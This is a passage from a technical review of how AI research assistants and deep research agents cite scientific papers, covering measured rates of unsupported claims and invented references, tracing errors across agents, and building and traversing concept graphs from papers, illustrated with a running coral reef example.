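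Retrieval mostly solved the problem of citing papers that don't exist, but it did much less to ensure that the cited papers support the claims. The best F1 score in the table is 63.1. A system would score 50 if half of its citations supported their claims and half of its claims were fully supported.

The press release also reports that OpenScholar beat GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5% in correctness. These appear to be percentage points on the computer science questions, where the preprint gives scores of 51.1 for OpenScholar, 45.0 for GPT-4o and 45.6 for PaperQA2. Correctness here measures how well an answer meets an expert-written rubric, and it can rise without any change in how well the answer's claims are supported. On citation F1, PaperQA2 matched or beat the 8B version of OpenScholar on three of the four question sets. Expert preferences are also weak evidence about citations. Experts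 preferred OpenScholar's answers to human-written ones 51% of the time with the 8B model and 70% with GPT-4o, but only 9% of 59 sampled explanations for these preferences mentioned citations.

Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) report lower figures in *VERICITE* for 500 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering benchmark. Four models answered each question from three or five PubMed abstracts, and an entailment classifier checked the cited abstracts sentence by sentence for support. It found support for 27% to 41% of sentence-citation pairs. The share fell further when the models received more abstracts, up to 15.

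Some of the failures may come from the scoring. A sentence that needs two abstracts to support it will fail when checked against each one separately, as claim 8 in the reef answer would. The classifier may also be stricter than a person, as Cochran's judge was. The study is more useful for comparing its own conditions than for estimating how often a reader would be misled.

The measured rate also depends on whether responses or individual statements are counted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 audit by Wu et al., who found that 50–90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These figures are compatible because a single unsupported statement means the response is not fully supported. If 30% of statements lacked support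 independently of one another, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported.

The same paper describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about journal articles on weather modeling, with 86–98% accuracy against human-checked answers. Extracting specified facts from an article is much easier than choosing what to claim and which of several papers to cite for it.

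### Lower accuracy when findings are combined

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and alternates between data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours. It reads about 1,500 papers in an average run. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) extracted 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists to judge each one. The scientists judged 79.4% accurate overall. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for statements based on the literature, and 57.9% for synthesis statements, which interpret the two together.

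The percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28, and 11 out of 19. Because there are only 19 synthesis statements, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is wide, from about 36% to 77%. They are still less accurate than the other statements (70 of 83 accurate) by more than chance would usually produce, although statements from the same report are not independent.

These figures measure whether statements are accurate, not whether the cited sources support them. The scientists did not see the papers or code that Kosmos cited, and they marked a statement "Supported" if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. A true statement with the wrong citation would therefore pass. The three reports were also ones the developers considered representative.

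Even so, we would expect the low rate for synthesis from the coral example, because no single source states such a conclusion.

### Invented references

A reference to a paper that does not exist is the easiest error to count, and researchers have tested newer models for it than for unsupported claims. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that *deep research agents*, which search in many steps and then write a long report, invented references more often on average than models that search once. They examined the web links in answers to 100 questions on finance, science and technology, and counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it.

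By this measure, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. The 10.7% mostly reflects Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied 73% of the two agents' links. It invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search.

In a closer comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may compound over many retrieval steps, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They could not inspect either system to test these explanations. They call their estimates conservative, although a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

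Developers can remove most dead links with a simple check. On a different set of questions, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link opens and looks for an archived copy. The tool does not test whether the page supports the claim. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

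The number of references a user asks for may also affect how often AI tools invent them. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, tested ChatGPT-5 with web search and three specialized AI tools on four cardiology topics between August 2025 and January 2026. In lists of up to ten references, they found small errors in titles and author names but no invented papers. They then asked ChatGPT-5 for longer lists of 11 to 22 clinical studies, to match the length of published reviews. Ten of the 59 references in these longer lists (17%) were invented.

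All ten invented references came after the 11th reference in their list. If ChatGPT-5 supplied exactly as many references as requested, only 15 came that late, so two-thirds of those were invented. Nine of the ten were in the longest list, which was also on the newest broad topic. Di Febo and colleagues suggest that a model invents references when a user asks for more than the literature contains. This is plausible, but the test can't separate the effect of the list's length from that of its topic, and they ran each prompt only once.

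Other tests of ChatGPT-5 and its competitors in medicine also found invented references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used orthopedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were invented. Fewer than half of the citations were correct in every detail. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every AI tool it tested except OpenEvidence returned some invented citations, usually in its first response.

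*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) is the broadest of the tests that include models from 2026. It counted a reference as fabricated if a bibliographic search could not find its title. The last column in the table excludes cases where the model declined to give a reference.

| Model | Released | Fabricated, of all responses | Declined | Fabricated, of references given |
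|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate of the four models as a share of all responses, but the highest as a share of the references given. It declined to give a reference more than half of the time. It may have answered mainly when the reference was easy to recall, or when it wrongly thought so, and we can't tell which from the totals. Comparing models on these figures therefore requires both columns.

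A physics test had a better outcome. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave about 40 references, all correct, in the one project where the researchers tried it. One project is too few to establish a low error rate, but it shows that the medical results do not necessarily apply to other fields or model settings.

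### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

Builders cannot tell which part of a system to repair from error rates for finished answers, especially in deep research systems, where several agents process the text before anyone reads it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to trace errors and applied it to three open-source systems: Nvidia AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They used general web research questions, only some of which were about science.

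In all three systems, a *searcher* condenses the pages that a search returns, a *researcher* writes notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a *reporter* that drafts chapters, and AI-Q has a *planner*. The method assumes that each agent's inputs are correct and tests the agent only against them. This makes it possible to locate an error and avoids comparing every sentence with hundreds of full documents.

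For each sentence the agent writes, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) extracts all the supporting passages from the agent's inputs. If these passages do not fully support the sentence, the judge labels it a *hallucination*. Otherwise, the judge discards the passages that had no citation and tests support again. If the sentence passes, the judge keeps only the passages whose citations also appear on the sentence and tests it a third time. Each sentence gets the label of the first test it fails.

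To see how the labels differ, suppose a researcher's note on the reef question contains these three sentences: "In laboratory tanks, a higher nutrient load sped up algal growth [P3]. In surveys of shallow inshore reefs, coral decline went along with algal growth [P4]. In a simulation, runoff made coastal water cloudy."

| Error type | What the orchestrator might write | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "A higher nutrient load speeds up algal growth on reefs [P3]." | The note covers only laboratory tanks. |
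| Uncited input reliance | "In a simulation, runoff made coastal water cloudy [P2]." | The sentence in the note had no citation. |
| Uncited output | "In laboratory tanks, a higher nutrient load sped up algal growth." | The orchestrator dropped the citation to P3. |
| Insufficient citations | "A higher nutrient load might contribute to coral decline by feeding algae [P3]." | The claim also needs P4. |

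The last three are citation errors, and a reader with access to all the papers might find all of those sentences well supported. The scheme counts everything from an invented statistic to a lost qualifier as a hallucination, so it can't be used to measure how often agents overgeneralize. This is a serious limitation when applying it to scientific text. An evaluator could fix it by adding a label for sentences that match the input except for their scope.

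To check the method, two people labeled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The kappa between the first two was 0.71. The automated label matched the final human label in 76% of cases (kappa 0.62), with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points because the sample was small. The check did not cover the other two systems. The method is accurate enough to find large differences between agents but not small ones.

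The researchers then sampled up to ten sentences per agent on each of 20 questions:

| System | Agent | Model | Outputs with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, excerpts from one page | Search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summary of several pages | Search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
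| MS-Agent | Searcher, excerpts from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

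Agents that summarized one page made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences, and the one that summarized several pages together did so in 62.0%. Combining documents may not be the cause, because the agents used different models, and AI-Q's summaries come from a commercial search service whose model is unknown. The range among the single-page agents, which did nearly the same task, shows how much the model can matter. A fair test would have one model summarize the same pages separately and then together.

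The type of error also varied between agents. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes of AI-Q's researcher but 31% of its orchestrator's. Multiplying these shares by the overall error rates shows that about 56% of the researcher's sentences and 10% of the orchestrator's were not fully supported by what the agent had received. In MS-Agent, hallucinations made up 92% of the researcher's mistakes, 78% of the reporter's and none of the orchestrator's. Hirsch and colleagues tentatively attribute the pattern to the orchestrator running on the strongest model in both systems. TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout, and most of its mistakes at every stage were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented precise statistic to a real source. In the 26-model biomedical test, gpt-oss-20b fabricated 89% of its references.

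### Errors that survive to the final report

Many of the sentences that agents write never reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also started from sentences in the finished reports that their citations did not support, and traced them backward. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's score is low partly because its reports sometimes cite internal note numbers, which mean nothing to a reader.

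The orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the final errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. Its share in AI-Q is high even though the researcher there made more than twice as many mistakes per sentence. This is partly because the tracing method starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first agent that fails its own test. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the last agent did something wrong, and other agents may have made mistakes in the same sentences. A builder who fixed only the orchestrator's citations could then find errors that earlier agents had made.

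Some errors pass unchanged through every later stage. In one AI-Q report, the searcher summarized pages about the US Space Force and invented a commitment to share tracking data. The researcher restated the commitment and attached the searcher's links, and the orchestrator accurately summarized the researcher's note. Both later agents passed their own tests, but the invented claim reached the reader with citations to real articles.

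In another case, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity, including commands that the cited manual did not contain. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about "managed capabilities", which was harder to recognize as false. Evaluators should therefore test the finished claim against the original documents and each agent's output against its inputs, because each test misses errors that the other finds.

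### Missing passages and too many passages

Some claims may be unsupported because the search never found the necessary text. *VerifAI* (2026), which describes a biomedical search engine, compared answers written from BioASQ's own reference abstracts with answers written from what the engine retrieved. Using the retrieved text lowered scores most on questions that ask for a list, by 22 to 31 percentage points on the three measures reported. For 13 of these 36 questions, the engine retrieved none of the reference abstracts.

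These are losses in answer quality. A missing passage leads to an unsupported claim only if the model fills the gap instead of leaving the item out. Better retrieval also won't fix citations if the model attaches them to sentences they don't support. When Ma and colleagues gave their four models the reference documents for each question, the answers improved, but the share of citations that supported their sentences barely rose. They infer that much of the problem lies in how models cite.

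OpenScholar's results appear to conflict with this. When Asai and colleagues removed the model that ranks passages, citation F1 on the computer science questions fell from 47.9 to 28.2 with the 8B model and from 39.5 to 22.9 with GPT-4o. Both findings can hold if poor passages make citations much worse but good passages are not enough to make them accurate. The two studies used different models, questions and scores, so their effects are not directly comparable.

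Adding more passages does not solve the problem by itself. In the OpenScholar tests, the standard Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five, but beyond ten both correctness and citation accuracy declined. Its citation F1 fell as low as 10, although the passages fitted easily within its context window. OpenScholar's specially trained 8B model and the larger Llama 3.1 70B stayed at around 40. The decline that Ma and colleagues saw with up to 15 abstracts is consistent with this. Because the right limit may differ between models, builders should measure citation accuracy at several passage counts for the model they use.

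### Memory and compression

A model can also write from memory when it has received suitable passages. In one of the AI-Q reports, the orchestrator cited a study of Japanese consumers and added details that were not in anything it had received. Some of those details do appear in the study, which Hirsch and colleagues take as a sign that the model had prior knowledge of the topic. Their method labels the sentence a hallucination, even though the study confirms part of it. The case resembles the post-rationalized citations that Wallat and colleagues described, except that here the log of what the agent received shows the mismatch.

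*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) argues that false citations arise when a model's attention layers, which read from the prompt, fail to coordinate with its feed-forward layers, which recall stored knowledge. The paper argues against attributing false citations simply to over-reliance on what the model learned in training, which is probably not the whole explanation. On the paper's account, the form of the failure changes with the size of the model. If so, a detector tuned on a small model may not work on a large one.

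Text also loses information when a system shortens it. AI-Q and MS-Agent copied excerpts directly from pages, but 3.8% and 6.4% of the excerpts, respectively, failed because removing the surrounding text had changed or obscured their meaning, and the page did not support them as they stood alone. A summary can lose more, because the model chooses which words to keep. In another example from AI-Q, the researcher's note gave the sum of a company's billion-dollar investment in AI and the share of annual revenue it represented. The cited press release supported only the sum. The percentage came from other documents that the researcher had not cited.

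Qualifiers are especially easy to lose this way, because a sentence stays grammatical and on topic without them. Suppose a searcher shortens P2 to "runoff raises the nutrient load of coastal water", which omits the simulation and the single wet season. A researcher copies the sentence into a note, and the orchestrator writes "runoff feeds coastal algae [P2, P3]". Only the searcher removed P2's qualifiers, but no later agent can restore them without returning to the paper. Systems for scientific text should carry the conditions of a finding (the organism, the setting and the type of study) in separate fields that each agent has to pass on, or keep the original sentence beside every summary. Keeping the original sentence is simpler and also gives the final check something to compare with.

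### Matching words without matching the question

The remaining possible explanation is that a model relies on text that resembles the question without assessing whether the text answers it. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for this inside Llama-3 8B Instruct, using three sets of general questions that require facts from several passages. For each answer they built an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are pieces of text at successive layers of the model and the edges estimate how strongly one node influences another. These estimates are approximate because they rely on a simplified copy of the model.

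The graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each question set differed consistently. The graphs for correct answers had longer chains of influence and more connections, and their influence was spread over more nodes. Incorrect answers depended more on the early layers, which the researchers associate with matching surface patterns.

Guo and colleagues then built a harder test of 667 questions in which every set of passages mixed useful text with distractors. When the model answered correctly, more of the influence stayed among the words of the question, especially in the early layers. When it answered incorrectly, the question influenced the parts of the answer that came from retrieved text sooner and more strongly. They call this *surface-aligned evidence grounding*. In the ecologist's search, the paper on forest clearing and river fish is the kind of text that could lead a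 model to do this.

A difference between right and wrong answers could be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, so the researchers also intervened in the model. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer in progress. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. This is some evidence for a causal role, but most of the errors remained. The three changes were made together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

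The study scored whether answers were correct, but a correct answer can still cite the wrong passage. Its results are therefore evidence about how models use retrieved text, and only indirect evidence about unsupported scientific claims. The study also found that correct answers have longer paths, but these paths connect pieces of text inside the model rather than concepts in an argument, so their length has no bearing on how long a scientific argument should be.

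## Building a graph of concepts from papers

Concept graphs usually store their edges as triples, such as (nutrient load, speeds up, algal growth). Each triple is a claim about a paper, usually written by a language model, so a graph can contain the same kinds of errors as an answer the model writes.

### Choosing the papers

Some systems build one graph from a fixed set of papers, and others build a new graph for each question. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one graph from 2,000 papers. They started from references in a UN climate assessment and publications from a climate model comparison project, followed citations for two levels, had a language model screen the results, and then added papers from a topic search. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026)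 describes DualGraph, a deep research system that builds a graph for each question from web search results.

People can inspect and correct a fixed graph before anyone relies on it. However, following citations tends to miss work that the researchers who wrote the starting papers did not know. Swanson's fish oil and Raynaud's articles did not cite each other, so following citations from one group would have been unlikely to lead to the other. A corpus that grows outward from coral papers could likewise miss P1, which is about hill slopes. A graph built for the ecologist's question would include P1 only if the search finds it.

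Even a large corpus leaves out many relations. In the climate graph, new entities per paper fell from 16.9 in the first 500 papers to 8.8 in the last 500, but 73% of the relations in those last papers were still new.

The builder also has to choose between abstracts and full texts. Abstracts take less computation to process and are somewhat easier to read correctly. In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the best model scored 0.74 on abstracts and 0.70 on full texts, out of a maximum of 1. But P2's abstract might not mention that the runoff was simulated.

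### Extracting relations

A language model can word relations freely or choose them from a fixed list. Free wording can express any finding, but it produces many names for the same relation. A fixed list allows automatic checks. Acharya and colleagues specify which types of things each relation may connect, so that only a climate model can have a component. In their example, CAM6 is the atmospheric component of the climate model CESM2, but a language model reverses the two. The software rejects the triple because CAM6 is not classed as a climate model. The same check would not catch a reversal in "coral decline causes algal growth", because both are ecological changes and either could be the cause.

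Models given a fixed list of relations sometimes misuse them. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B extract triples from diabetes papers using relations from a medical vocabulary. One triple gave "urban area" as the finding site of diabetes, although that relation requires a part of the body. Another named mammography as a method for diabetes only because both words appeared in the same abstract. The model also proposed seven relations between obesity and diabetes, including "part of" and "cause of", when only "associated with" was valid.

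A vague relation avoids such errors but can lose the finding. In an example from *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), an actor's nomination for an award became "associated with" the award. For P4's surveys, though, "associated with" would be faithful, and the "contributes to" arrows in the coral example already overstate the surveys' findings.

Extractors also miss relations, and few studies count how many. *Enhancing Academic Paper Recommendations Using Fine-Grained Knowledge Entities and Multifaceted Document Embeddings* (2026) counted them for an extractor based on grammatical templates. The extractor missed about 3% of the links between tasks and evaluation metrics, but about 21% of the links between entities of the same type. Some of the misses came from sentences that spread a relation over several clauses, as P2's does. An extractor that caught only the first half of P2's sentence would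 lose the edge from runoff to cloudy water, and with it the three-hop path to coral decline.

The choice of model also changes the graph. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, gave seven models the same instructions and the same papers on child wellbeing. GPT-5.4 produced 10,307 nodes and 6,601 edges, while GPT-4o produced 6,890 nodes and 3,994 edges. Two teams using different models on the same papers could therefore find different paths, or one could find a path where the other finds none.

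### Merging different names

Next, the builder has to decide which names refer to the same concept. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) distinguishes *false splits*, which leave one concept spread over several nodes, from *false merges*, which combine different concepts. Keeping "soil runoff" and "runoff" as separate nodes is a false split, which only hides a path. A false merge is more dangerous because it creates paths that no paper supports. *An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data* (2026) explains that the merged node connects parts of the graph and changes the shortest paths.

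Builders differ in how much they risk:

- **Exact matching.** Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Knowledge Model*, merge claims from different papers only if their wording and parameters match exactly. They use similarity in meaning for browsing, never for merging. This prevents most false merges but leaves many splits.
- **Similarity thresholds.** Acharya and colleagues merge a name automatically if its embedding similarity to an existing node is at least 0.80. Below that, down to 0.55, a language model picks the best match using the source passage. For names of climate models, where one character can matter, they compare the spelling instead.
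- **Compatible descriptions.** *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) merges two nodes of the same class if their details differ but do not conflict. Under this rule, P2's nutrient load could merge with P3's if only one of them had a stated concentration.

The last case shows that merging two concepts is also a scientific claim. Using a single "nutrient load" node implies that the load in P2's simulation and the load in P3's tanks are the same thing. Standardizing names can also change meanings in smaller ways. In *ClimateViz* (2025), a model replaced "Greenland" with "Greenland Ice Sheet" and "led to" with the weaker "contributes to".

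Spelling errors and run-together names add false nodes. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, extracted club memberships from scanned social registers and compared the resulting graphs with hand-checked ones. The worst extracted graph had more than twice the true number of nodes. Adding or deleting edges at random, a common way to simulate extraction errors, did not reproduce the distortions they found, so it's a poor way to test how well a graph tolerates errors. This is probably also true of graphs built from papers, though papers are much more complex than social registers.

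### Adding missing relations

Extraction often leaves a graph in disconnected pieces, and a system can't find a path between them. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) measures the share of a paper's concepts that have an edge to another concept. If the share is below 80%, a language model proposes more relations. The software accepts a proposal if both concepts came from that paper, the relation has a label and a description, and the triple is new. These conditions don't require the paper to state the relation, and *Ground, Iterate, Trace* notes that the procedure does not verify scientific correctness.

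In a graph for the reef question, a model asked to fill gaps across papers might add an edge from forest clearing to coral decline. The graph would then present the hypothesis the ecologist wants to examine as a finding. Returning to the text is safer. *SAFE* (2026) has a model reread the original passage alongside the triples already extracted and list only the facts that the first pass missed. DualGraph searches for new evidence about a promising gap and adds the edge only if the evidence supports it.

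Chen and colleagues connect fragments by adding broader concepts, such as linking "infant television viewing at 12 months of age" to "infant media exposure". They also split compound concepts into parts. These two steps raised the share of nodes in the largest connected group from 16% to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 0.4% to 2% for GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues point out that more connections are not always an improvement. A path through "infant media exposure" can join findings about different ages, just as a path through "runoff" joins a river basin to a simulation.

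### Removing noise

Builders can filter triples by checking each against its source. Acharya and colleagues store a supporting passage with every triple. Software checks the types and confirms that the passage occurs in the paper, and a language model then judges whether the passage supports the triple. These filters reduced 39,964 triples to 23,327.

The filters probably removed many good triples too. On a sample of 1,000 unfiltered triples, pairs of human annotators agreed about 95% of the time, with kappas of only 0.62 to 0.69. This implies that the annotators accepted more than 90% of the sample, yet the filters discarded 42% of all triples. Most of the discarded triples may therefore have had a supporting passage but failed another check, such as the type check.

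Another option is to drop edges that appear only once. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Edge, Doubt the Arrow*, extracted 1.17 million distinct cause-and-effect pairs from hospital discharge summaries, of which 96.4% occurred once. They kept the 42,798 that appeared in at least two summaries. This filter makes sense for discharge summaries, where a common cause should recur, but in research papers an edge that appears once may be a new discovery. Each edge in the coral example comes from a single paper, so the filter would delete the whole graph.

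### What the published error rates measure

Published error rates for extraction range from about 1% to well over half. The table shows what each one measures.

| Source | Result | Who judged | Compared with | Missing relations counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.97% of 3,904 objects hallucinated | Language model, then experts for flagged cases | Full text of 100 papers | No |
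| Acharya and colleagues | 1.04% of 23,327 filtered triples wrong | Language model | Supporting passage | No |
| Shi and colleagues | 2.4% of 6,014 triples anomalous | Not stated | Evidence extracted from web pages | No |
| Belova and colleagues, Qwen3-32B graph | 59.8% of 515,460 triples not accepted | Qwen3-32B | Source passage | No |
| Zhang and Zhang, GPT-5 mini | F1 of 0.24 out of 1 | People | Sentences in abstracts | Yes |

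The 0.97% is best read as a minimum, because experts reviewed only the cases that the judge model had flagged and errors it missed are not counted. The objects also include whole claims and steps of reasoning, which can include more conditions than triples can.

The 1.04% error rate is measured after filtering. The last filter and the final score both test whether the passage supports the triple, so a low error rate is almost guaranteed.

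In the DualGraph study, 1.48% of triples were related to the evidence but not stated in it, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% had a distorted meaning or direction. The evidence consists of short extracts that a model made from web pages. If the model misread a page, the triple could still match the extract and pass the check.

Belova and colleagues set a harder task, in which the judge rejected triples that the passage did not support, that misused a relation, or that added nothing of medical value. Their own system, a small model trained on diabetes papers and an existing medical graph, did better, with 69.8% of its triples accepted. But the results depend heavily on the judge. In a separate check of whether triples made medical sense, Qwen3-32B rejected 31.4% of the Qwen3-32B graph, while Gemini rejected 0.3%.

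Only Zhang and Zhang penalized missing relations. People had labeled pairs of entities in abstracts about language technology, and 90% of the pairs had no relation. GPT-5 mini classified 57% of all pairs correctly. Since only 10% of the pairs were related, at least three-quarters of its mistakes must have been relations it assigned to unrelated pairs. Its F1 was 0.24, which looks worse than its accuracy because F1 was averaged over the relation types, with rare types counting as much as common ones. A model trained on the labeled data reached 0.74.

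A builder can't take any of these figures as the error rate for a new graph. A more useful estimate would come from having people label every relation in a few dozen passages from the builder's own corpus, then counting both the false triples and the missing ones.

### Whether the arrow points the right way

A triple can link the right concepts in the wrong direction. The diabetes graph listed a stroke as the cause of the embolism that had led to it. The direction is harder to establish in P4, because its surveys can't show whether algae killed the coral or spread over coral that had already died.

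Lan and colleagues tested how reliable such arrows are. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, had extracted causes and effects from 328,839 discharge summaries. The researchers matched the extracted phrases to standard medical concepts and compared the arrows' directions with those in SemMedDB, a database of relations that separate software extracted from PubMed. Where SemMedDB contained both directions, they used the one supported by more publications.

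The comparison with SemMedDB covered 4,943 relations, about 30% of the graph. The two sources agreed on direction for 73.6% of them, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. SemMedDB has many errors of its own, so the remaining 26.4% is not the graph's error rate. When the researchers required at least ten supporting publications per relation, agreement rose to 79.3%, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from SemMedDB. Both sources come from text, so they may also repeat the same mistakes.

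The researchers hoped that patient records would provide an independent check, since a cause should usually enter a patient's record before its effect. The order of diagnoses indicated a direction for only 686 relations and matched SemMedDB for 54.2% of them, compared with 69.4% for the language model on the same relations. It would have reversed 304 arrows, 204 of which had agreed with SemMedDB. The likely reason is that hospitals record a condition when they discover it, which may be long after it began. An older set of records gave similar results, with 70.5% agreement for the language model and 50.9% for the order of diagnoses.

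Wrong arrows also affect answers. When Lan and colleagues used the order of diagnoses to set the direction of the graph's arrows, retrieval found the expected answer for 77.8% of test questions, down from 86.3%.

Distorted meanings and directions together affected only 0.27% of triples in the DualGraph study, which compared each triple with the text it came from. Lan and colleagues compared their triples with other literature, which may be why their results seem to conflict with DualGraph's. An extractor can accurately copy a direction that is wrong in the source, so builders need to check triples against both the source text and other literature. When a study shows only a correlation, they should store an edge without a direction.

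### What a triple leaves out

Even a correct triple leaves out most of what a scientist would want to know about a finding. The table gives examples of details that fuller versions of the invented papers might contain.

| Lost detail | What the paper might report | What a reader of the edge might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Species | P3 grew a single species of alga. | Algae on the reef respond the same way. |
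| Dose | P3 added far more nutrients than rivers carry. | Ordinary runoff is enough. |
| Study design | P2 ran a simulation. | Someone measured the effect at sea. |
| Uncertainty | P1's estimate included the possibility of no change. | Clearing forest reliably increases runoff. |
| Tested or asserted | P4 asked whether cloudy water harms coral. | P4 found that it does. |

The last row is easy to overlook. A paper may state a hypothesis in its introduction and reject it in its results, and an extractor that reads a few sentences at a time can store the hypothesis as a finding. A graph that records only positive relations cannot record the rejection.

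Checking each triple against its passage doesn't solve this, because most judges would accept a triple that only drops a condition. Every edge in the reef graph could pass this check, and together the edges could still form a path that the papers don't support.

One remedy is to put the conditions into the node names, as Chen and colleagues do in their first extraction step. But "runoff in a simulation of one wet season" then matches nothing in P1, which is partly why their graphs started out fragmented. Huang and colleagues store each claim as a full sentence and record its experimental conditions separately. Builders who prefer triples can keep short concept names for finding paths and attach the original sentence and conditions to each edge, as with summaries. The software can then find the path through "nutrient load" and show that one side of it comes from a simulation and the other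 from a tank.

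## Choosing a path through the graph and holding the model to it

The small reef graph has two paths from forest clearing to coral decline, but a graph of real papers can have hundreds. A system therefore needs a rule for choosing one path and a way to keep the model on it.

### Shortest, varied or random

A shortest-path search spreads out from the starting concept one hop at a time and stops when it first reaches the target. From forest clearing, it reaches soil runoff in one hop, nutrient load and cloudy water in two, and coral decline in three, through cloudy water. It stops there, so the model never receives the four-hop path through algae.

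A short path gives the model fewer claims to get wrong. Dubey describes shortest paths as compact and reliable, but mostly limited to what a field already agrees on. Length also depends on how finely the papers divide a process, so it can change even when the process doesn't. If P4 had linked cloudy water to less light, and less light to coral decline, both paths would have four hops and the search would have to break a tie.

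A *k-shortest-paths* search continues past the first path and lists the k shortest in order, so with k = 2 it finds both routes to coral decline. In a larger graph, many of these paths would differ by only one concept. Dubey's system therefore penalizes a path that overlaps by more than 30% with one it has already selected. It measures *Jaccard overlap*, the number of items that two paths share divided by the number that appear in either. For the reef paths, the result depends on which items count:

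| Items compared | Shared | In either path | Overlap | Effect of a strict 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, including endpoints | 3 | 6 | 50% | Rejects the second path |
| Concepts, without endpoints | 1 | 4 | 25% | Keeps it |
| Edges | 1 | 6 | 17% | Keeps it |

If endpoints count toward the overlap, the limit also favors longer paths. Two paths of L₁ and L₂ hops that share only their endpoints contain L₁ + L₂ different concepts, two of them shared. Two such three-hop paths therefore overlap by 2/6, or 33%, and the limit rejects the second even though it describes a different mechanism. After a three-hop path, the next one needs at least four hops to pass. Anyone who compares short paths with varied ones should check for this effect, because the rule alone can make the varied paths longer.

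A *random walk* follows a randomly chosen edge from each concept until it reaches the target, a dead end or a step limit. In the reef graph, the only choice comes at runoff, so the walk takes each path half the time. In a real graph, runoff might have ten outgoing edges, and the walk would take one of the two useful ones only one time in five. Dubey includes random walks mainly as a weak baseline, though they can still find something in sparse graphs. A later section explains the scores used to compare these strategies.

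### Hubs and sparse regions

Some concepts are hubs that connect to almost everything. Suppose the reef graph also had a node called "environmental stress", with an edge from forest clearing and another to coral decline. The shortest path would run through that node in two hops and explain almost nothing. Random walks also tend to end up at hubs, because so many edges lead there.

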